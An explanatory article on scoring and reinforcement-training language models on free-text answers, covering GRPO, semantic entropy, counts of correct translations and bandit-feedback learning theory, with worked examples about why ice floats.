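# Scoring free-text answers: why open generation is harder to optimise and evaluate than fixed-label classification

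## Labels, free text and rewards: the basic ideas

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one label from a short, fixed list. A spam filter, for example, computes one score for "spam" and one for "not spam" for each email, and outputs the label with the higher score. To measure the filter's accuracy, someone runs it on emails that people have already labelled and calculates the share for which its label matches the human one. Two people who do this with the same emails will get the same number, and neither has to read the emails.

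A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly answers questions in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Suppose the question is "Why does ice float?" and a teacher has written a good answer: "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." The model gives two replies.

- Answer A: "Frozen water weighs less per unit volume, so it stays on top."
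- Answer B: "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water."

Anyone who remembers some school physics can see that Answer A is right and Answer B is wrong, but string comparison does not show this. A program that requires an identical string, as the spam count does with labels, rejects both answers. One that counts shared words wrongly ranks B above A, because B keeps nine of the teacher's ten words and A has only three. The surface form of an answer, its exact wording, is a poor guide to what the answer means.

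The spam filter avoids this trouble because its output space, the set of all answers a system can give, has only two members, and people settled the meaning of each in advance. A language model's output space contains every string it could write up to some length limit, which is far too many for anyone to mark.

### How a language model produces a string

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser might split "unsinkable" into "un", "sink" and "able". The vocabulary is the finite set of tokens a model can use. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on the question and what it has written so far. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes the usual mechanism, in which a neural network scores each token and a final "softmax" layer turns the scores into probabilities.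 Each step is therefore much like the spam filter's classification, but with many more labels.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) writes the product with one extra factor, for a special symbol that ends the string:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(end | all the tokens)

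Suppose a model answers the ice question with "It is less dense." and gives the five tokens (the full stop counts as one) probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the end symbol 0.9. Multiplying these invented figures gives about 0.039, so the model would write exactly this string about four times in a hundred. Longer strings are much less likely. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000.

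To write an answer, the program normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end symbol or reaches the length limit. Each draw affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so the same question can produce a different answer on each run. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at the limit of 0 the program always takes the most likely one. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning for its R1 model, then at 0.7 in the second stage because higher values there made the text incoherent (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

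The product has no term for truth. Answer B and the teacher's sentence begin with the same five words, so the factors for those words are the same in both. If the model gives "less" a probability of 0.7 as the sixth word and "more" 0.2, and the remaining factors are about equal, it will write the false sentence twice for every seven times it writes the true one.

Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model first learns by adjusting its weights to make existing text more probable, token by token. The correct label at each position is the next token in the text, so nobody has to judge which sentences are true. When the model writes its own answer, there is no existing text to check it against.

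### The correct set and the reference answer

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the correct set, which is all the finite outputs that correctly answer the question. For an email with an agreed label, this set has one member, so a string comparison is enough to grade a response. The correct set for the ice question contains the teacher's sentence, Answer A and a great many paraphrases that nobody has written down.

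The teacher's sentence is a reference answer, which is an answer known or assumed to be good that a grader can compare others against. It is only one of the possible correct answers. Chandak and colleagues also assume that every response is definitely right or wrong, which is reasonable for the physics of ice. The assumption fits less well if the request is to explain the physics to a six-year-old, because true answers can differ a lot in quality.

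Some kinds of generation avoid most of this difficulty. A maths problem may have a single number as its answer, and although the model can write that number in many equivalent ways, Chandak and colleagues note that symbolic rules can often recognise them as equal. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could extract it and check it by rule. For programming problems, the team ran the model's code against test cases. The working before the answer could take any form, so the output space was still as large as ever, but the score was clear because a program could easily check the part of the output that mattered. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, make the same distinction across model training, separating checkable tasks like these from tasks that depend on subjective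 human judgement.

Labels are less clear-cut than the spam example suggests. An email from a shop the recipient once bought from is spam to some people and not to others. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, describes how researchers came to doubt that each item has one correct label. It cites a result from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as more people gave ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates plain errors (carelessness, misread instructions, a faulty interface) from real differences in how people read an item. It reports that in two public datasets of human judgements on model answers, over 30% of examples contain disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

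A short list of labels makes disagreement easy to handle. If seven people out of ten call an email spam, an evaluator can record the split and compare it with the classifier's predicted probabilities. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes shared tasks that score systems this way. If ten people are asked why ice floats, they will probably write ten different strings, and an evaluator has to work out which of them mean the same thing before a tally is useful.

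### Two uses of a score

A scorer is any program, model or person that gives an answer a score. People use scores for two purposes. The first is to measure a model. They give it a fixed set of questions, score its answers, and compare its average score with another model's. The scoring doesn't affect what the model writes, so if the scorer makes a mistake, the average is a little off.

The second purpose is to train the model. The score is then called a reward, and the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a question. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward of answers drawn from the policy. As Lambert explains, the usual set-up treats a complete answer as a single action with a single reward, however many tokens it contains. A scorer's mistakes matter more in this second use, because training makes the kinds of answers it accepts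 more common, including those it accepts by mistake.

Training directly on reference answers, called supervised fine-tuning, is simpler than using rewards, and developers do it too. Wang and colleagues show that this method raises the probability of every token in the written answer by the same rule, whether the token conveys the point or is only a habit of phrasing. For the ice question, it would train the model to reproduce the teacher's sentence. A reward can also credit Answer A, which the teacher never thought of, but a person or program then has to recognise that Answer A deserves the credit. Many answers need this kind of judgement. R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 project, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, which required scoring about 5.3 million answers.

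### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, normally trains a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect, which gives a baseline for judging each result. GRPO drops the second model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and R1-Zero used 16, for 32 questions at a time.

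In each step, the program samples a group of answers to a question from the current policy, and the scorer gives each answer a reward. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table gives a worked example with an invented group of four answers to the ice question. One pair of columns uses a scorer that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other pair uses the crude scorer from the beginning, which scores an answer by the share of the teacher's ten words that appear in it.

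| Sampled answer | Reward, right or wrong | Advantage | Reward, shared words | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen water weighs less per unit volume, so it stays on top. (A) | 1 | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.275 |
| Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. | 1 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.425 |
| Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water. (B) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.325 |
| Water pushes cold things upwards. | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.475 |

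The update makes both true answers more likely with the first scorer, but with the second it makes a true answer less likely and a false one more likely. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and no later part of the step would detect the error.

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole answer and applies it to every token, including the five of ten words in Answer B that come before its mistake. Comparing answers within the group partly corrects this. Under the first scorer, the words "Ice floats because it is" get a push of +0.5 from the second answer and −0.5 from the third, and these cancel because the context is the same. The remaining push falls on "less" and "more" and the words after them. Without such a pair in the group, the penalty would be spread over the whole sentence.

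The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. In a group of 16 with eight right answers, the division doubles every advantage, while with only one right answer it multiplies them by about four. Lambert sees a drawback in removing the division, because a hard question that one sample in 16 gets right may be the one worth learning from. Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the length of an answer, as GRPO does, because this makes the update for each token weaker in a long wrong answer than in a short one. They argue that this may account for part of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Their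 variant drops both divisions, so the advantage is the reward minus the group average, as in the table.

In either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and this happens most with questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had to avoid this problem when training a model to get out of a room in a game. The game normally allowed 20 steps, which was enough for every attempt to succeed, so the experiment cut the limit to between four and seven.

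The opposite case is harder to fix, because changing the limit does not help a model that never produces a right answer. Liu and colleagues therefore checked before any training whether their models could solve maths problems at least once in eight tries. All of them could do so often enough to give the method some right answers to use.

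## How many possible answers there are, and how many are right

A model's chance of finding a right answer in eight tries depends on what share of its answers are right, and has little to do with how many strings it could write in principle. "A large output space" can refer to at least four counts: all possible strings, the strings a particular model is likely to write, the correct strings, and the different meanings among them. For one short answer, these counts can range from one or two to a number with 94 digits.

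### Possible strings and plausible strings

A spam filter chooses between two labels, so its choice can be recorded in one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A language model chooses a token at every position, so the number of possible strings multiplies with each one. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 20 tokens allow 50,000^20 strings, or about 10^94. Recording which one the model wrote takes 312 bits (20 positions at 15.6 bits each). Including shorter strings would hardly change the total, because there are only a 50,000th as many strings of 19 tokens.

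Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no trained model would write. If only three tokens are plausible at each position, the count falls to 3^20, about 3.5 billion, or 32 bits. The three is also invented, but in *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the equivalent number for real models, which they call the branching factor.

The branching factor is calculated from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of a single step is the sum of each token's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, which corresponds to 2^1 = 2 choices. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, which corresponds to 2^0.47, or about 1.4 choices. The branching factor for a whole answer is 2 raised to the power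 of its average entropy per token.

The table shows how many 20-token strings each branching factor would give. These counts are rough because the measured branching factors are averages over answers of other lengths.

| Choices per token | Source of the figure | Strings of 20 tokens | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | Measured: a reasoning model on science and maths questions | about 63 | 6 |
| 2.17 | Measured: a model writing stories, after fine-tuning and preference training | about 5 million | 22 |
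| 3 | Invented | 3.5 billion | 32 |
| 4.05 | Measured: the story-writing model before that training | 1.4 trillion | 40 |
| 50,000 | The whole vocabulary | about 10^94 | 312 |

The sampling settings lower the measured values somewhat. At each step the program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and it used a lower temperature for the science questions than for the stories. Also, no sharp line separates plausible strings from implausible ones, because a softmax layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

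Even so, the differences are large, and they depend much more on the task and the training than on the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant usually divides the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer the cut can be tenfold, from 12 choices to 1.2. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, since the words already written limit what can follow. Even at 1.28 choices per token, however, a 100-token answer has about 53 billion plausible versions.

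A set of plausible answers can be small and still be mostly wrong. This would happen if a model nearly always generated the explanation that ice floats because it is denser than water.

### Counting the correct translations of one sentence

For most questions, nobody has tried to list every correct answer. Translation is a good place to try, because the source sentence determines what the answer must mean. For *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built a tool that let people record enormous numbers of correct English translations without typing each one.

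An annotator starts with short phrases. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", the annotator might type five equivalents of "primer ministro", such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". The tool stores them on a "card", which the annotator can then use inside longer phrases, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". Those two patterns give ten phrases. Two forms of the name (with and without "Silvio") and three ways of arranging name and title bring the total to 60, from 13 short entries. A sentence containing six phrases with 60 wordings each would have 60^6 translations, or about 47 billion, if every combination worked.

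The annotators did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and spent two to two and a half hours on each. Some were native speakers of the source language, and others were English speakers who worked from existing translations. The table gives the median number of translations per sentence.

| Whose work | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.5 million | 5.2 million |
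| Two annotators | 47 million | 110 million |
| All annotators, sets pooled | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, phrases mixed | 210 billion | 850 billion |

The last row comes from combining one annotator's wording for part of a sentence with another's for the rest. One such combination, "the approval level was practically zero", was in neither annotator's own set.

Even billions of correct translations are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, there are about 10^113 possible strings of 24 words, so 21 billion correct ones would be about one in 10^102. A program that typed words at random would almost certainly never find one. A trained model does not search at random, so the number of possible strings is a poor measure of how much training it needs.

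The counts also depend on the annotators and the material they work from. For Chinese, native speakers produced a median of 100,000 translations each, while English speakers who could consult four existing translations produced 7.8 billion.

Some of the translations are bad. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 stored sentences closest to human and machine translations, and 90% of these were grammatical according to at least one speaker. This test was lenient, and it covered only grammar and a tiny fraction of the set. Many good translations are also missing. When other translators had independently translated the same sentences, turning their versions into the nearest stored translation took edits amounting to 19% of the stored translation's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were minor, such as an optional "the" or a different spelling of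 a name.

Even an incomplete set of acceptable translations is useful for scoring. The HyTER score is the smallest number of word edits needed to turn a translation into one from the set, divided by the length of that nearest sentence, so a translation in the set scores zero. On average, machine translations scored 1.9 times as high as human ones. With BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, and a single reference, the ratio was 1.15 on a comparable scale. Scoring against a single reference penalised good human translations that were worded differently from it.

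Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, repeated the exercise from English into Czech and found that word choices cannot always be combined freely. In English, "The city council approved a new regulation" has 18 versions if the writer can choose between two names for the council, three verbs and three words for the regulation. In Czech, the noun for the council determines the ending of the verb, the verb determines the case of the noun for the regulation, and that noun determines the ending of "new". The team therefore wrote a tool that combined only compatible pieces. Their dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), has 15,431,447 translations, on average about 300,000 per sentence.

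Two translators worked separately on 25 of the sentences. On average, only 4.4% of their combined translations appeared in both sets, so each had probably found a small part of the possible translations. Bojar and colleagues also admit that their idea of equal meaning is "not strict". For example, they treat "regulation" and "directive" as interchangeable, although a lawyer might object.

### Grouping strings by meaning

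The billions of possible wordings for the ice question may express only a handful of explanations. Counting those explanations requires a rule for when two strings mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses entailment, where one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same meaning class if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" on its own makes no claim. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

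A small language model trained for this task compares the answers. The program attaches the question to both answers and runs the model in each direction. If both results are "entailment", the answers go in the same class. To save time, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class, and starts a new class if none matches. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 model outputs by hand and found that the automatic decisions were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

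The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it. A right meaning can therefore be very likely even though none of its wordings is. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these class probabilities:

semantic entropy = − Σ p(class) × log₂ p(class)

Suppose a program samples ten answers to the ice question and gets ten different strings. Seven of them mean that ice is less dense than water, and three mean that ice floats because it is colder. Treating the strings as ten equally likely outcomes gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which makes the model look as uncertain as it could be. Grouping them gives two classes with shares of 0.7 and 0.3:

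−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

That is slightly less than the 1 bit that an even split between two meanings would give. This version uses the share of samples in each class, so it also works when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities. The original method adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled strings.

Semantic entropy is useful because a model's answers tend to vary more in meaning when it is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in a trivia set and found an average of 1.89 meanings for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty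 score than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 and entropy over strings scored 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5.

Both results concern agreement among a model's own answers. If all ten samples repeat the same popular misconception, the semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

### Meanings that a sample misses

Ten sampled answers can show at most ten meanings, and rare meanings often do not appear. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) treat this like the ecologist's problem of estimating how many species live in a forest from the animals caught in a few traps. They found that semantic entropy calculated from ten samples is usually too low because it leaves out the meanings that have not appeared.

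The standard tool, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of samples whose meaning appeared exactly once as the probability that the next sample will have a new meaning. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) applies it to 15 answers to the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. For comparison, the true value in the example is 0.21, which assumes that the model would give each of 21 other answers with a probability of 0.01.

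The estimate is very close, but it depends on just three answers. If one of them had been another "Saudi Arabia", the estimate would have dropped to 0.13. Vipulanandan and colleagues call this fragility and propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 0.5 when answers that appear only once make up much of the sample.

Estimating the number of meanings is harder than estimating the probability of a new one. McCabe and colleagues describe a simple conversion:

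estimated meanings = meanings seen × samples ÷ (samples − one-offs)

For the oil example, this gives 6 × 15 ÷ 12 = 7.5 meanings, but under the example's assumptions there are 27. The formula assumes that unseen meanings are, on average, as likely as seen ones, so it misses a long tail of rare answers. McCabe and colleagues' method uses the larger of this estimate and a second one based on how strongly the sampled answers entail each other. With ten samples, their method gave entropies closer to a 100-sample value than two older methods did, for all five models and four datasets. However, the 100-sample value came from the same kind of automatic grouping, so the comparison would not reveal mistakes in the grouping.

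Answers to a question can differ in meaning and all be correct. McCabe and colleagues compiled 131 questions that each have several right answers, as many as 722 in one case. One question asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven, who wrote hundreds. "Für Elise" and "the Moonlight Sonata" are both correct, but they belong to different meaning classes because neither entails the other. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 100 times, the number of different meanings it gave had little relation to the number of correct ones.

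### How finely to divide meanings

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that entailment is the wrong test, and that two answers should match if they give the same fact in reply to the question. They collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, like "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The entailment model gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would often put two matching answers in separate classes. A common alternative, the sentence encoder, converts each text to a list of numbers and compares the lists. It made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 between a correct answer and a copy in which only the key fact had been changed.

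These pairs were chosen to be difficult, so the 0.29 does not contradict the over 90% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found on ordinary samples. Entailment can also merge answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers, using examples that treated two correct answers to a question as the same and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using this encoder to form the classes raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 across 18 combinations of models and datasets. This training is reasonable when all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, as with capital cities, but if the question asked for a work by Beethoven, it would teach the encoder to treat different works as the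 same answer.

The right test also depends on what the answer is for. Some models answer by writing a function call, a structured command that tells another program what to do. Two calls are equivalent if they run the same function with equivalent inputs, whether or not one entails the other when read as English. In an experiment with one model, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 when calls are grouped by entailment and 0.75 when they are grouped by plain string matching. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a much looser test. It groups answers by their core clinical idea, so two answers that recommend the same class of drug can count as the same. That may be fine for testing a model's general knowledge, but a pharmacist filling a prescription needs to know the specific drug.

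The number of possible answers depends on how finely they are grouped. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes sampling texts from models and grouping them more or less finely. When the groups were fine enough to separate near-paraphrases, almost every new sample seemed new. With coarse groups, new items ran out and the total could be estimated. The number of meanings a model can produce is therefore undefined until someone decides how different two texts must be to count as separate meanings.

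### Vague answers, false details and poems

Some answers can't be sorted cleanly into classes at any level of detail. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers into two classes and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

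Accepting entailment in one direction would fix this case but cause problems in others, because every member of a meaning class must match every other. A vague answer can be compatible with several precise ones, so "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. The three answers cannot all be in one class, and there is no good reason to group "1998" with one date rather than the other.

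A right answer with one false detail causes a different problem. An example is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, which is densest at 10 °C." The explanation is right, but the temperature should be about 4 °C. The teacher's sentence does not mention a temperature, so it does not entail this answer, and the two-way test treats the two as different. It would do the same if the answer had said 4 °C, because it detects added information but not whether that information is true. A coarser rule that compares only the main explanation would group all three answers together and miss the error.

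Splitting an answer into separate claims helps. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from biographies of 21 people written by OpenAI's GPT-4. For each claim, a model wrote questions that it would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. If the new answers disagreed, the claim was suspect. This method would test the density and the temperature in the ice answer separately, but someone would still have to decide how much a wrong temperature matters to judge whether the whole answer belongs in the correct set.

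Poems are harder still. Suppose someone asks for two lines about a frozen lake and gets this:

> The lake has pulled its white lid shut
> and kept the fish from winter.

"The lake has frozen over, which protects the fish from the cold" means much the same thing, and a generous reader might accept that each entails the other, but only one of them works as a poem. Ten good poems about the lake would probably fall into ten classes and have a semantic entropy of 3.32 bits, the same as ten conflicting guesses about why ice floats. Grouping paraphrases removes differences in wording that a scorer should ignore in factual answers, but wording is part of a poem's quality, so the grouping also removes some of what the scorer is supposed to judge.

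## What a larger answer space costs a learner

Intuitively, a model with more possible answers should learn more slowly from a reward, because each reward gives information only about the answer the model tried, and the model has more answers to try. By this reasoning, a language model that can write 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens should hardly learn at all.

The flaw in this argument is inferring how many answers a model has to try from how many are possible. Rewards do carry very little information, and theorists have measured how much this hinders learning, but language models still improve when developers train them on rewards.

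### Being told only "right" or "wrong"

Suppose a program has to sort photographs into 10,000 categories. In ordinary training, it sees the correct category after each guess, so it needs to make at most one mistake on any photograph. If it finds out only whether its guess was right, it could make 9,999 mistakes on the same photograph, or about 5,000 on average if it guesses in random order. Researchers call this limited information "bandit feedback", after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, not what the others would have paid. A spam filter loses nothing under bandit feedback because it has only two labels, so finding out that one is wrong reveals that the other is right.

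Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, worked out the cost for a learner that can apply what it learns from one input to the next. They start from a hypothesis class H, which is a set of rules that each assign one of K labels to every input. The complexity of the class, L(H), is the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of inputs can force on the best non-random learner if it sees the right label every time. If some rule in H is always right, a learner with bandit feedback can keep its mistakes below

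4 × K × log K × L(H)

For some classes, a learner must make at least (K − 1)/2 times L(H) mistakes, so some dependence on K is unavoidable. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues later removed the log K factor for learners that may guess at random, leaving a bound proportional to K (*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, 2024). If no rule in H is perfect, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule. Daniely and Halbertal found that bandit feedback then multiplies the regret by at most about √K, which is 100 for the 10,000 categories.

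These results support the argument that a larger output space slows learning. However, they describe the hardest hypothesis classes, and some classes are much easier. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, showed that the best achievable regret, in the worst case for a class of a given size, is roughly

min( |H| + √T, √(K × T × log |H|) )

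Here |H| is the number of rules in the class, T is the number of guesses the learner makes, and K is again the number of labels. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. It takes the smaller of two amounts, only one of which includes K.

Suppose a learner makes a million guesses at the 10,000 photograph categories. If the class has 1,000 rules, the first amount is 2,000 and the second is about 263,000, so the number of labels hardly matters. The learner incurs a one-off regret of about |H| while finding out which rules are good, and after that its regret grows at about the same rate as if it saw every right label. If the class has a billion rules, the first amount is over a billion and the second is about 455,000, so the large number of labels has its full effect on regret.

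A language model falls in the harder case. If each setting of its weights counts as a rule, a model with a billion 32-bit weights has 2^(32 billion) rules. The result also assumes that each input has one correct label, or at least a number that stays small as K grows. Erez and colleagues give a more general version that replaces √T with √(s × T), where s is the largest number of correct labels. For a sentence with 21 billion correct translations and a million guesses, this comes to about 145 million mistakes, which is more than the number of guesses, so the bound guarantees nothing. Extra correct answers should make it easier to hit one by chance, so this is a limit of the proof and does not show that translation is hard to learn.

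Other theorists have replaced K with quantities that describe the problem better. Erez and colleagues cite one refinement that counts only the labels that rules in the class give to a single input. If every rule chooses among the same three labels for a photograph, the other 9,997 do not increase the number of training examples a learner needs. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that this number depends largely on the "bandit DS dimension" of the class. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, explain that this dimension counts the alternatives that agree everywhere except at one input, and that bandit feedback can rule out these alternatives only one at a time.

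Hutton and colleagues also change the kind of question a learner may ask. In their example, a doctor wants to know which species of bacterium has infected a patient. Each drug works against a known group of species, so giving one tests the whole group at once. If there are drugs that halve the candidates each time, ten yes-or-no results can identify one species among 1,024, whereas testing one species at a time could take 1,023. Learning under bandit feedback is therefore slow partly because each "wrong" rules out so little.

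Each free-text question also has many correct answers, a case most of this theory leaves out. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that, with a finite set of labels, a learner told only whether its answers are right or wrong can in principle learn the same classes as one given complete lists of the correct labels. But its learners try labels uniformly at random during training, and for a 24-word translation, such a learner would find a correct string about once in 10^102 tries.

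### The chance that a sampled answer is right

A language model's answers in training come from its own policy and not from random typing, so what matters is how much probability the policy already gives to the correct set. Call this probability p. In GRPO, the training method described earlier, a group of answers teaches the model something only if their rewards differ. With a right-or-wrong reward, the group must therefore contain at least one right and one wrong answer. For a group of eight, the chance of this is

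1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

Here p^8 is the chance that all eight answers are right, and (1 − p)^8 is the chance that all eight are wrong. The table gives the result for eight answers and for the group sizes DeepSeek used, 16 and 64.

| Chance p that one answer is right | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
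| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The formula does not include the number of possible strings. A model that can write 10^94 strings and is right half the time gets something to learn from in nearly every group. A classifier with only two labels that gives the right one a probability of 0.001 needs an average of about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 answers, to get one mixed group. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time gets as few mixed groups as one that is right 0.1% of the time, although the second model still has nearly everything to learn.

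Larger groups help, but when p is small, the share of mixed groups grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers sampled. At p = 0.001, going from 8 answers to 64 raises that share from 0.8% to 6.2%. At p = 10^−102, no practical group size would make a difference.

The size of the output space can still matter indirectly. If a question requires a long answer in which every part has to be right, p may be very low because there are many places to go wrong. Suppose an answer has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.9, whatever came before. It gets all 20 right about 12% of the time. At 0.7 per step, that falls to 0.08%. But p can be high for a long answer if most mistakes are harmless, even if the number of possible strings is larger still.

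### How pretraining raises that chance

Before a model receives any reward, it has usually been pretrained to predict the next token in existing text. Pretraining differs from bandit learning because the text supplies the right token, out of perhaps 50,000, at every position, and one update raises the probability of that token while lowering the others. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* that supervised learning receives a score for every possible choice at once, while reinforcement learning has to sample a choice to find out how good it is.

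Pretraining greatly increases p. If each token were chosen uniformly from 50,000, the five tokens and end symbol of "It is less dense." would come up about once in 10^28 tries. With the invented probabilities used earlier for a trained model, the same string comes up about once in 26 tries. The model's p for the ice question would be higher than that, because other correct explanations count too. Pretraining therefore removes most of a search that would be impossible with rewards alone.

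Pretraining raises the probability only of answers that resemble the training text. If most of the pages a model learned from repeat a misconception about ice, pretraining makes the misconception more likely. The probability of a right answer may also stay very low when the question is about something the text never mentions. Supervised fine-tuning on a few written answers can help in both cases, because it shows the model a right answer instead of relying on the model to generate one by chance.

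Sharing weights across answers further reduces the trial and error a model needs. When an update makes "Ice floats because it is less dense" more likely, it changes weights that the model also uses for other wordings, so the model does not have to try each paraphrase separately. Yehudai and colleagues tested this idea in a small simulation. Their program had to learn which of two actions would earn a reward in a given situation, while other actions never earned one. They then added many copies of every action, so the program had far more choices but none that worked differently. A network whose final layer started with the same weights for all copies of an action learned faster than one that started with random weights, even though the shared weights contained no information about which actions were good.

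### Earlier attempts to shrink the space

In 2019, Choshen and others found that reinforcement learning mostly helped translation systems where the right token was already fairly probable. Yehudai and colleagues suspected that the vocabulary was too large, so they trained systems to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English with either a vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens or one of 1,000. Each system learned first from human translations, then from a reward based on BLEU, which measures word overlap.

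| Vocabulary | Average BLEU before rewards | Average BLEU after rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 to 31,000 tokens | 17.4 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 tokens | 15.2 | 16.4 | 1.2 |

The system with the smaller vocabulary improved four times as much from the rewards but still ended up with worse translations. It also started out worse, which may have left more room for easy improvement. A smaller vocabulary does not necessarily reduce the number of possible sentences, because the system can spell out a rare word with several short tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the number of choices at each step can affect training, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the number of possible answers.

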